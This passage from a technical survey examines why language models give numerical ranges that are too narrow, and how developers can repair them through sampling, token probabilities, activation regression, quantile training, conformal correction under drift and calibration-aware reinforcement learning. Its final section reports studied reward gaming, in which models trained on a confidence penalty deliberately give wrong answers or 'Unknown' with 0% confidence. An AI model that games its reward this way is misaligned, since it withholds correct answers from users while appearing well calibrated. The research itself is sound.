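If the misses were independent, accurate 90% ranges would contain the true value between about 88 and 92% of the time, allowing for chance variation, so even the best result is clearly too low.

The models' ranges contained the true value less often as the numbers grew. Most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10. When it was above 100,000, as city populations usually are, most models fell below 65% and several fell below 50%. Large numbers could come from harder subjects, so their size may not be the cause.

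The models gave wider ranges where their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. Their ranges contained the true value about 86% of the time when they stopped after one round of searching and 65% when they went on for five, probably because they searched longer on harder questions. An assistant that has searched several times without finding a clear answer should therefore give a wider range than it otherwise would.

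Some of the misses must have been very large, because GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3 on the logarithmic score, and the width of a range whose upper bound is three times its lower bound adds only 1.1. The model may have confused units. With natural logarithms, writing millions instead of billions, and so missing by a factor of 1,000, adds 138 points. One such mistake in every 100 questions would raise the average by 1.4.

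### Mixed results for the newest models

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026) found that models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time and were wider for results that were harder to predict. Vivalt asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 to predict the results of economic experiments from the plans that researchers had registered beforehand. The models had no search tool, and the results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff.

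Several features of this test may have helped. The prompt included an instruction to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling error in the experiment. The results were also on a common scale and mostly small. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for GPT-6 Astra. A model can use the usual size of such effects to set a sensible width for its range, even with little information about the particular experiment, but populations and prices have no usual size. GPT-6 Astra's 862 predictions also cover only 21 papers, and predictions for the same paper may be right or wrong together.

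The same model, GPT-6 Astra, did badly on *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which gave AI agents datasets and the software to analyse them. The datasets were invented, so the agents could not answer from memory. Only 46% of GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value, and every other model also fell short of 95%. Across the models, about 72% of the ranges that missed had a good centre but were too narrow. One possible reason is that many of the datasets replace an important variable with noisy measurements of it, and a standard calculation of the margin of error ignores that noise. A model that runs code can therefore still give a bad range if its calculation leaves out a source of error.

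### Ranges that hardly widen

A 99% range should be much wider than a 60% range for the same question. In tests of small or older models, the confidence level made almost no difference to the width.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and had them answer with a range of powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at a stated confidence of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

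The researchers propose that models ignore the tails of their own distribution, which they call a "perception tunnel". According to this hypothesis, a model forms a full probability distribution for the answer, but each time it responds it uses only a slice of it and treats the slice as the whole. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, and its position varies from one response to the next. A 90% range then cuts 5% off each end of the slice, which leaves 90% of β. If the full distribution is correct,

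coverage = β × stated level

With β = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three stated levels, which is close to the results for GPT-4o-mini. But the stated levels are too close together for a good test, since any explanation that predicts flat coverage would fit about as well.

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested the same model at confidence levels from 60 to 95%. The table shows its coverage on numerical questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The prediction uses β = 0.706, which makes the formula match the result at 95%.

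| Stated level | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 69% |
| 70% | 49% | 68% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |

The formula fails at the lower levels. Because β is at most 1, it also implies that coverage can never exceed the stated level, yet the 60% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time. So at least for this model and these questions, ignored tails can't be the main explanation.

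A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o-mini knew about two thirds of the answers and was far off on the rest. One question in the study was how many doses of a typhoid vaccine doctors recommend. A model that knows the answer is three will include it in its range at any confidence level, while a model that is badly wrong will miss it even at the highest level. If this explanation is right, coverage mainly measures how much the model knows.

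Part of the hypothesis may still be right. Coverage rose to between 85 and 90% when Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers, so the model's distribution was evidently wider than the ranges it stated.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels but did not widen them enough, so the gap between stated level and coverage grew. With β = 0.84, the tunnel formula also predicts a growing gap, from 13 percentage points at 80% to 15 at 95%. But any tendency to widen ranges too little would have a similar effect.

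Asking for a specific confidence level increases coverage. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68% of the time when it was asked for a range without a level, and 75% of the time when it was asked for a 90% range. Assistants often leave the level out when they give a range unprompted. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 estimated 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, and gave a separate estimate for the city. It didn't give a probability for the range, so readers had no stated level to check its coverage against.

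### Why the results differ

Coverage figures for different stated levels are hard to compare, because 65% coverage is worse for 99% ranges than for 80% ranges. The last column of the table therefore shows how many times wider each set of ranges should have been. The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve around the centre of the range, so the factors are only a rough guide.

| Study | What models estimated | Stated level | Coverage | Times wider |
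|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Past population statistics | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 |
| Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Effects in supplied data | 95% | 46% | 3.2 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Finance, medicine and general knowledge | 95% | 21–67% | 2.0–7.3 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in later news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1.3–1.9 |
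| Vivalt | Results of new experiments | 80% | About 80% | About 1 |

Coverage differs between tests only partly because the tests used different models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges for population statistics contained the true value 42.6% of the time. In another, its 90% ranges for numbers in the news did so 65 to 73% of the time, even without a search tool. GPT-6 Astra's results differed even more between experiments and supplied data. Coverage on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to coverage on another.

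Some questions left out information that the models needed. Hobor and colleagues asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", and the answer depends on the survey's cutoff. GPT-4o-mini's lowest result, 21%, comes from questions about company reports. The prompts, as Bahaj and colleagues describe them, contained the questions without the reports. A well-calibrated model would give very wide ranges for such questions or decline to answer.

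The wording of the request may also matter. The question about Germans used the term "95% confidence interval", which in a survey usually describes sampling error. If 40% of 500 respondents give some answer, that interval extends only about 4 percentage points either way. A model that read the request this way would give a narrow range even if its estimate could be far off. But ambiguous wording can't fully explain the low coverage, because Bahaj and colleagues asked for two bounds that the model "should be 95% sure" contain the answer, and coverage was still far too low.

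More reasoning improved coverage in some tests but not in others. When Qin and Andriushchenko raised the reasoning effort from low to high, Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65 to 73%, but GPT-5.1's stayed between 76 and 78%. Renda and colleagues found no important effect. In the test by Hobor and colleagues, more effort produced wider ranges but no significant change in coverage. The news questions in this experiment came with background information, while the survey questions did not. Reasoning can help a model combine facts from a news summary, but it can't supply a survey result that the model never learned.

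The results for search were similar. In a small experiment with 25 questions per dataset, Hobor and colleagues gave four models web search. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had calculated the statistics themselves, so the web probably contained few of them but many similar ones for other groups or years. As in the earlier tests of search, pages about a slightly different quantity could have misled the models.

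News articles helped more on questions about the news, mainly for weaker models. But even on these questions, GPT-5.1's ranges contained the true value 74.6% of the time with search, slightly less often than with background information alone. Developers should therefore test ranges both with and without search.

### Memory and change

A range around an old figure can be too narrow because it allows too little for errors in the model's recall or too little for change since the figure was recorded. Most of these tests measure only one of these two problems.

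The questions by Hobor and colleagues and by Renda and colleagues measure only overconfidence about what a model knows, because they are about existing data and the true values can't change before the model answers. The same is true of nearly all the questions by Epstein and colleagues and by Bahaj and colleagues, because the answers to those don't depend on today's date.

To test only whether a model is overconfident about change, researchers must give it the correct past values. *TinyCast* (2026) does this with a small forecasting model, not a language model, that predicts the next values in a series from the past ones. The model's 80% ranges contained 68.0% of the actual values, so ranges can be too narrow even when the starting figures are right.

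*QuantSightBench* tests both what a model knows about past values and how well it predicts change. To predict the shortage of silver in 2025, a model has to know roughly how large it was before and judge how much it will change. Some questions may involve hardly any change. Two of the paper's three examples ask how many people died in an Air India crash in June 2025 and how much money rich countries promised developing countries for climate measures in November 2024. A model could have looked up or remembered both numbers. The best result of 79.1% therefore doesn't measure how well models predict change.

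Low coverage alone doesn't show why a model's ranges are too narrow. In the city example from the section on drift, the old figure had an error of 1% and uncertain growth added 1.25%, for a combined 1.6%. A model that allowed only for the error in the old figure would give 90% ranges with about 70% coverage. One that allowed only for uncertain growth would have about 80% coverage. Both would look overconfident, but the first would need better information about growth and the second a better sense of how reliable its old figure was.

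None of these studies tests the most common case, in which a user asks for a current figure and the assistant remembers an old one. The assistant's range would have to allow both for misremembering the old figure and for any change since then. A model whose ranges usually contain the true values of past statistics might therefore still give ranges that are too narrow for current ones.

### People make similar mistakes

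People also give ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision, and according to Bahaj and colleagues, it is the form of overconfidence that studies of people find most consistently. In research reprinted in 1982, Alpert and Raiffa measured it by asking people for ranges around their best guesses. Soll and Klayman (2004) counted how many of these kinds of ranges contained the correct answer, and tests of language models now use the same measure.

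People improve their ranges when they see other people's answers to the same question, but a similar method failed for GPT-4o-mini. Bahaj and colleagues showed the model several of its own earlier ranges, described as answers from a group of people, and asked it to propose a better one. Its average coverage on the general-knowledge questions fell from 68% to 59%.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that 11 models, like people, were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. They also asked how likely the true age was to fall within fixed ranges of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years either side of the guess. They calculated the correct probabilities from official US life tables.

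| Distance from the guess | Average stated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The stated probabilities moved in the right direction but not far enough. Models trained to reason before answering had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others. If stated ranges for dated numbers follow the same pattern, they will be much too narrow for an old figure from a fast-growing suburb like Celina and too wide for a number that hardly changes.

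## Computing and correcting ranges outside the model's stated answer

The ranges that models state are usually too narrow, so developers may want to get a range another way. They can compare repeated answers, read the probabilities behind a single answer, fit a regression to the model's internal activations, or retrain the model to output bounds instead of text. The resulting ranges may still contain the true value too rarely. Conformal correction can fix this using past questions, but its guarantee fails as numbers become outdated.

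### Asking the same question many times

Language models pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different numbers. A developer can collect many answers and use the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% range. This works with any model and needs only the question, but every extra answer takes as much computation as the first.

The simplest version uses the smallest and largest of 19 answers as the bounds. A 20th answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list, and it falls outside the range only if it comes first or last. The range therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of containing it. With ten answers, the chance would be 82%.

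However, this is the probability that the range contains the model's next answer, not the true value. A model that has memorised New York's population for July 2024 might answer 8,478,072 all 19 times, and the range would have zero width. Elbadry and colleagues found that the variation between ten answers hardly showed which facts had changed since a model's training. Repeating the question also can't reveal a memory error that the model makes every time.

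Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, spreads out its answers. Epstein and colleagues describe a way to choose it: collect answers to training questions at several temperatures, then keep the temperature with the best interval score among those with enough coverage. They didn't run this experiment because of the cost. Testing the seven temperatures they suggest would have taken 70,000 answers, with 20 for each of their 500 training questions at each temperature.

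Another proposal is to ask the model repeatedly for a range instead of a number. If the "perception tunnel" hypothesis is right, each stated range reflects a different slice of the model's full distribution. When a slice holds 65% of the distribution, the lower bound of a 90% range can fall anywhere from about the 3rd to the 38th percentile. The developer would therefore take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds, rather than averaging them. But nobody has tested this method, and the hypothesis predicted GPT-4o-mini's coverage badly at lower stated confidence levels.

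### Reading the probabilities of possible answers

A model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word, or a piece of a word or number) that could come next. If the whole answer fits into one token, a single request is enough to calculate a range. Epstein and colleagues tested this on FermiEval, their benchmark of estimation questions whose answers are all powers of ten. They had GPT-4o-mini reply with only the exponent, then took the most likely exponents and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%.

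Suppose the model gives 10⁶ a probability of 55%, 10⁷ 25%, 10⁵ 12% and 10⁸ 5%. For a 90% range, the developer adds the probabilities from largest to smallest until the total passes 90%. Here the first three add up to 92%, so the range is 10⁵ to 10⁷.

These ranges contained the true value far more often than the ranges in GPT-4o-mini's answers. At the 90% level, however, their interval score was worse, probably because they were much wider. At the 95% and 99% levels, the score improved.

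Most populations and prices don't fit into one token. In Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, every digit is a separate token, so a first digit of 8 could begin 8 thousand or 8 million. If a model stores short numbers as single tokens, a developer could ask for the population in hundreds of thousands, so that 8.5 million becomes 85. The provider must also reveal the token probabilities. Epstein and colleagues tested proprietary models from three companies, and only OpenAI revealed enough of these probabilities.

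Probabilities read after a model has written out a calculation tend to give ranges that are too narrow, because most of the probability falls on that calculation's result, even if a different calculation would have given a different number. An outdated figure that the model has memorized also has a high probability, for the same reason that it appears in every repeated answer.

### Estimating from internal activations

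While a model processes a question, it computes thousands of internal values, and these can hold a better estimate than the one it writes. In *Revealing economic facts*, Bank of England researchers Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested this on statistics for regions and companies. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the beginning of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the 4,096 values in one layer after the last word. Then they fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, to predict the true statistic from those values. For US counties, they tested the regression on states left out of the fitting.

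The regression ranked regions and companies more accurately than the model's written answers for most statistics. Its advantage was largest for uncommon ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days in arrears, where the written answers clustered on a few values. For population and unemployment, the written answers were as good or better. Fifty known values were enough for the regression to outperform the written answers on nearly all the statistics. It also outperformed a reasoning model on most of them, although that model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer.

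For this method, a developer needs access to the model's internals and a separate regression for each statistic. When Buckmann and colleagues trained regressions on other statistics, the estimates were usually worse than the model's written answers. Their main measure, rank correlation, shows whether the estimates are in the right order but not how far off they are. The regression also gives only a point estimate, so the developer has to build a range from the regression's errors on regions left out of the fitting.

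The known values can be newer than the model, which might make the method more useful for dated numbers, though the researchers didn't test this. For example, a developer could fit the regression to this year's estimates for 50 cities and use it to estimate this year's population of other cities. This might correct for some of the population change the cities share.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, asked Llama 2 to continue series of numbers and collected 100 answers for each. They then trained a small neural network to predict the percentiles of those answers from Llama 2's internal activations. On artificial series like the ones in its training, the network's 90% ranges contained about 91% of Llama 2's answers. On real data from collections it had not trained on, the ranges contained 82%, or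 68% if the network had trained only on artificial series.

Once trained, the network needs much less computation than repeated sampling. A related network that predicted only the average answer was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 answers. But the predicted ranges approximate those from repeated sampling, so they have the same weakness. The 91% is the share of the model's own answers, and if those answers all repeat an outdated figure, an accurate network will predict a very narrow range around it.

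### Training a model to output bounds

Developers can also change the model so that it outputs percentiles instead of words. This is a form of *quantile regression*, and it relies on a penalty called the *pinball loss*. For a predicted percentile *q*, a true value *y* and a level τ between 0 and 1,

loss = τ × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*

loss = (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) otherwise

The lower bound of a 90% range has a level of 0.05, and the upper bound has a level of 0.95. For the lower bound, each unit of distance from the true value adds 0.05 to the loss if the true value is above the bound and 0.95 if it is below. By the same reasoning as for the interval score, the expected loss is lowest when 5% of the true values are below the lower bound.

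The sum of the two pinball losses is proportional to the interval score. For the range 8 to 12 and a true value of 13, the sum is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. Multiplying this by 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% range, gives the interval score of 24 calculated earlier. A developer who trains with the pinball loss is therefore optimising the measure that testers use.

Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) applied this to prices in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*. The team, mostly at Amazon, swapped the next-word prediction layer of the open model Mistral-7B for one that outputs 200 percentiles, then trained the whole model on item descriptions and prices. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between a percentile's level and the share of true prices below the price predicted for that percentile.

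| Items | Listings for training | Average error of the median | Average width of 95% ranges, relative to the price | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 500,000 | 16.9% | 92% | 4.2 points |
| Used cars | 350,000 | 6.3% | 20% | 5.4 points |
| Boats | 8,000 | 21.2% | 128% | 7.6 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model, had average errors of 38.5%, 275% and 30% for single estimates, even with hundreds or thousands of example listings in its prompt. A simpler method that looked up the prices of similar Amazon products had a calibration error of only one point, but its ranges were on average six times as wide as the price.

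The calibration error of four to eight points is an average over 200 percentiles. A 90% range depends on only two of them, and those two may be much further off. The method also needs a lot of training data. Its average error was 39.8% with 1,000 Amazon listings and 24.3% with 100,000.

The main problem for current prices is the age of the listings, some of which were five to ten years old. The model learned what items cost then, and nothing in its training would widen its ranges for a user who asks today. It would need new listings or a separate correction for price drift.

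### Conformal correction with 19 past questions

Training with the pinball loss doesn't guarantee the stated coverage. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that neural networks trained this way can give ranges that contain the true value far too rarely. They therefore correct the ranges with past cases that they kept out of the training. Epstein and colleagues apply the same correction to the ranges that language models state. With 19 past questions and a level of 90%, it has four steps:

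1. Get the model's range for each of the 19 questions.
2. Calculate how far each true value lies outside its range. This score is the larger of (lower bound − true value) and (true value − upper bound), so it is negative if the true value is inside.
3. Sort the 19 scores and take the 18th smallest.
4. Move both bounds of every new range outwards by this amount.

Suppose the questions are about unemployment in 19 countries. If the model gave a range of 4.0 to 4.6% and the true rate was 4.9%, the score is 0.3 points. If it gave 5.0 to 6.0% and the true rate was 5.2%, the score is −0.2, because the true rate is inside the range and 0.2 points from the nearer bound. Let the sorted scores be

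−0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, **0.7**, 1.6

Eleven of the 19 original ranges (58%) contained the true rate. The 18th smallest score is 0.7, so a new range of 4.2 to 4.8% widens to 3.5 to 5.5%.

The argument is similar to the one for 19 repeated answers, but it applies to the true value. The new question also has a score, which is still unknown. If the new question is interchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined list. The corrected range contains the true value if the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest old one, which holds for 18 of the 20 places, or 90%. For *n* past questions and a level of 1 − α, the developer takes the score whose rank is (1 − α) × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

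This argument doesn't require a bell curve or a good model, though a bad model gets wide ranges. If a model's original ranges were too wide, the chosen score is negative and the correction narrows them.

However, the 90% is an average over all the sets of past questions that the developer might have drawn, and some sets contain too few hard questions. With 19 past questions, about one set in 20 gives coverage below 77%. With 199, about one set in 20 gives coverage below 86%, so a developer should use a few hundred if possible. The 90% is also an average over all kinds of questions, so coverage can be too high for numbers that change slowly and too low for numbers that change quickly.

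### Scaling the correction with the width

Moving every bound by the same amount works poorly for city populations. An extra 100,000 people on each side would hardly matter for Tokyo but would make the range for Celina far too wide. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) describes a version that divides each score by the width of its range. The developer then multiplies the chosen ratio by the width of the new range to find how far to move its bounds.

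Suppose a model gave a range of 900,000 to 1,100,000 for a city with 1,150,000 residents. The true value is 50,000 above the top of a range that is 200,000 wide, so the ratio is 0.25. If the 18th smallest ratio is 0.5, every new range grows by half its original width on each side. A range of 50,000 to 60,000 becomes 45,000 to 65,000, and one of 8.0 to 8.6 million becomes 7.7 to 8.9 million.

Sesia and Candès found that the constant correction gave slightly narrower ranges than the scaled one on all 12 datasets they compared, with about the same coverage. But each dataset had only one kind of outcome in one unit. An assistant that answers questions about both villages and countries has more to gain from scaling, because the figures differ so much in size. Scaling works only if the original widths carry some information about the likely error, and it can't widen a range whose two bounds are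 equal.

### How much coverage the correction recovered

On FermiEval, the correction raised coverage to near the stated level for all the proprietary models that Epstein and colleagues tested. The table compares the three kinds of range for GPT-4o-mini. A lower score is better.

| Stated level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, token probabilities | Score, corrected ranges |
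|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The corrected ranges had the best score at every level, so the extra width was worthwhile. They may still be too wide to be useful to a reader. The bounds are powers of ten, so a correction of two turns a range of 10⁵ to 10⁷ into one of 10³ to 10⁹.

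Hobor and colleagues used a scaled correction for their questions about population statistics, where the stated 95% ranges had contained 9 to 44% of the true values. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They measured each error from the model's best estimate instead of from the nearer bound:

new range = estimate ± *m* × width of the stated range

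The multiplier *m*, learned from 30% of the answers, was typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes the corrected ranges as 2 to 5 times as wide, but the formula extends *m* times the original width on each side of the estimate, so they are 4 to 10 times as wide. If a model estimates 20% with a range of 18 to 23% and *m* is 3, the corrected range is 5 to 35%.

Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past questions for each model and subject, but 15 are too few to guarantee 95% coverage. The new score can fall in any of 16 places relative to the 15 old scores, so even a range based on the largest old score has a guaranteed coverage of only 15/16, or about 94%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage requires at least 19 questions, and guaranteeing 90% requires at least nine.

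### Why the guarantee fails as numbers age

The guarantee assumes that the old and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities of their scores. Questions about ageing numbers violate this assumption. A developer might learn the correction from values three months old, while users ask about values 18 months old. The new scores will then tend to be larger than the old ones, and more than one in ten will exceed the correction.

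Suppose the number follows a random walk, drift is the only error, and the width of the model's range doesn't depend on age. The standard deviation then grows with the square root of time, so it is √(18/3) = 2.45 times as large after 18 months as after three. The corrected range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side at three months, but only 1.645 / 2.45 = 0.67 at 18 months, which covers 50% of the values in a bell curve. Coverage falls even faster if the number grows steadily at an uncertain rate, because the standard deviation is then proportional to age.

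| Age of the value | Coverage, random walk | Coverage, steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 90% |
| 6 months | 76% | 59% |
| 12 months | 59% | 32% |
| 18 months | 50% | 22% |
| 24 months | 44% | 16% |

Errors that don't grow with age slow the decline in coverage. If memory errors account for half of the variance at three months and a random walk for the other half, coverage at 18 months is 62%, still far below 90%. The developer would not notice this without testing older values.

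### Fitting the correction by age

The most direct remedy is to group past questions by the age of the value and calculate a separate correction for each group. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) mentions this kind of grouping, known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The method assumes only that questions within a group are exchangeable. If they are, coverage is at least 90% in every group, not just on average across all ages.

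Each group needs enough questions of its own. Four age groups and three kinds of statistics make 12 groups, so 199 questions in each would total 2,388. A new model also has no past questions for the age groups its users will reach later. Its developer will have plenty of cases eighteen months after the cutoff, but by then many users will have received ranges that were too narrow. Until then, the developer can use an older model's errors, assuming the new model's errors are similar.

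Another option is to widen the range with a drift formula before applying the scaled correction. In the random-walk example, the range would be 2.45 times as wide at 18 months as at three. Each error divided by its range's width would then have the same distribution at both ages, so one correction could serve both. But this works only if the formula matches how the number changes. If the number instead grows steadily, the error is six times as large at 18 months as at three, and coverage still falls to 50%.

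### Giving recent cases more weight

Barber and colleagues keep all past cases but give older ones less weight. The newest case might have a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99² (about 0.98), and so on. The new question counts as one more case with a weight of 1. Its true score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The correction is the smallest score for which the cases scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight.

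The method still promises 90%, minus an allowance for how different the past cases are from the new one. For each past case, this difference is 0 if swapping it with the new one would leave the probabilities unchanged, and at most 1. The allowance is the weighted average of these differences. With weights that fall by a factor ρ at each step, Barber and colleagues derive two simple limits for independent cases:

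- If conditions drift gradually, by at most ε per case on the same scale from 0 to 1, coverage falls short by at most 2ε / (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is two percentage points.
- If conditions changed abruptly *k* cases ago and have been stable since, coverage falls short by at most ρ^*k*. With ρ = 0.99, that is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

The second limit would apply after a new census or a changed definition, and it shows how long the correction can take to recover. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old cases faster but leaves fewer effective cases. With ρ below 0.9, the old cases together never reach 90% of the total weight, so a 90% range becomes infinitely wide. The developer must also choose the weights before looking at the errors.

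In a test by Barber and colleagues on Australian electricity data from the 1990s, 90% ranges that weighted all past cases equally contained the true value 85.2% of the time. Giving recent cases more weight raised this to 89.0% and made the ranges about 7% wider. When the prediction model also gave recent data more weight, coverage was 89.3% and the ranges were narrower than the original ones. Updating the estimate can therefore be better than only widening the range around it.

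For an assistant, the most recent past question isn't always the most relevant. Just after the Census Bureau publishes new estimates, the latest estimate for New York is much newer than the one available a month earlier was at that time. Weights can instead favour past questions where the published value was about as old as the current one, which is less rigid than dividing questions into separate groups by the value's age.

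### Updating after every hit or miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level itself. The method starts with a miss rate of α = 10%, and after each question it changes the rate that it uses for the next range:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points, so the next range is wider. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 points. One miss therefore balances nine hits, which is the right proportion for 90% coverage.

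This guarantee holds no matter how the numbers change. With these settings, the share of misses after *T* questions differs from 10% by at most 181/*T*. The bound isn't useful for the first 181 questions. After 1,810, coverage must be at least 80%, and after 18,100 it must be between 89% and 91%. These are worst cases, and coverage usually gets close to 90% much sooner.

Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily volatility of 12 shares. A correction with a fixed level lost much of its coverage in some periods, such as during the 2008 financial crisis for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae. With updating, coverage over any two-year period stayed near 90%, varying about as much as would be expected by chance.

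*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the whole sequence. After a long run of misses, the method can also produce an infinitely wide range, which counts as a hit but gives the user no information.

Updating also needs the true value soon after each answer. That value is available every trading day for share prices, but the Census Bureau publishes new city populations only once a year, so the method would get no results for months and then hundreds at once. For such numbers, a separate correction for each age is more practical, and the developer can recalculate it after every release.

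## Training models to give accurate ranges

Conformal correction adjusts a range after the model has stated it, but the model itself still gives ranges that are too narrow. Developers can also try to train the model to give better ranges, usually with *reinforcement learning*. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns depends on how the answers are scored, and the most common scoring method doesn't account for uncertainty.

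### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

Developers who train models to reason often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to keep it accurate.

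In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After training with this reward, the model answered 63% of the test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. It would have had the same error if it had claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after.

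### A penalty on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, and the reward is

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model gives 100% confidence, the reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.20. If the model gives 60% confidence, the reward is 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36, which is the highest possible.

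When the model states its confidence honestly, it earns *p*² on average for an answer that has a probability *p* of being right. This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

On the test questions, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On the six other sets, the error was 0.21, less than half the error with the ordinary reward. With an error that large, an answer given with 80% confidence could still be right only about 60% of the time.

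RLCR scores one answer and one probability, which suits names better than numbers. If New York has 8.58 million residents, the answers 8.5 million and 85 million both count as wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the method to several answers with a confidence for each, but a close answer still earns no more than a distant one. A developer could count any answer within 1% as correct. The model would then learn to state the probability that the true value falls in a range of fixed width, whereas giving a 90% range requires it to choose the width that makes the probability 90%.

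### Answering wrongly on purpose

RLCR works only if the reward for correct answers is large enough compared with the penalty. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) compared 13 reward functions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, an even smaller model, on questions with some of the source text removed.

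| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

If training uses only the penalty, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some of the trained models did something similar, replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

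With the penalty doubled, deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence raises the expected score only on hard questions. The deliberate mistake scores zero, while an honest answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* × (2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. Accordingly, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. The size of the drop is difficult to predict, however, because the doubled penalty made almost no difference on one set of maths problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

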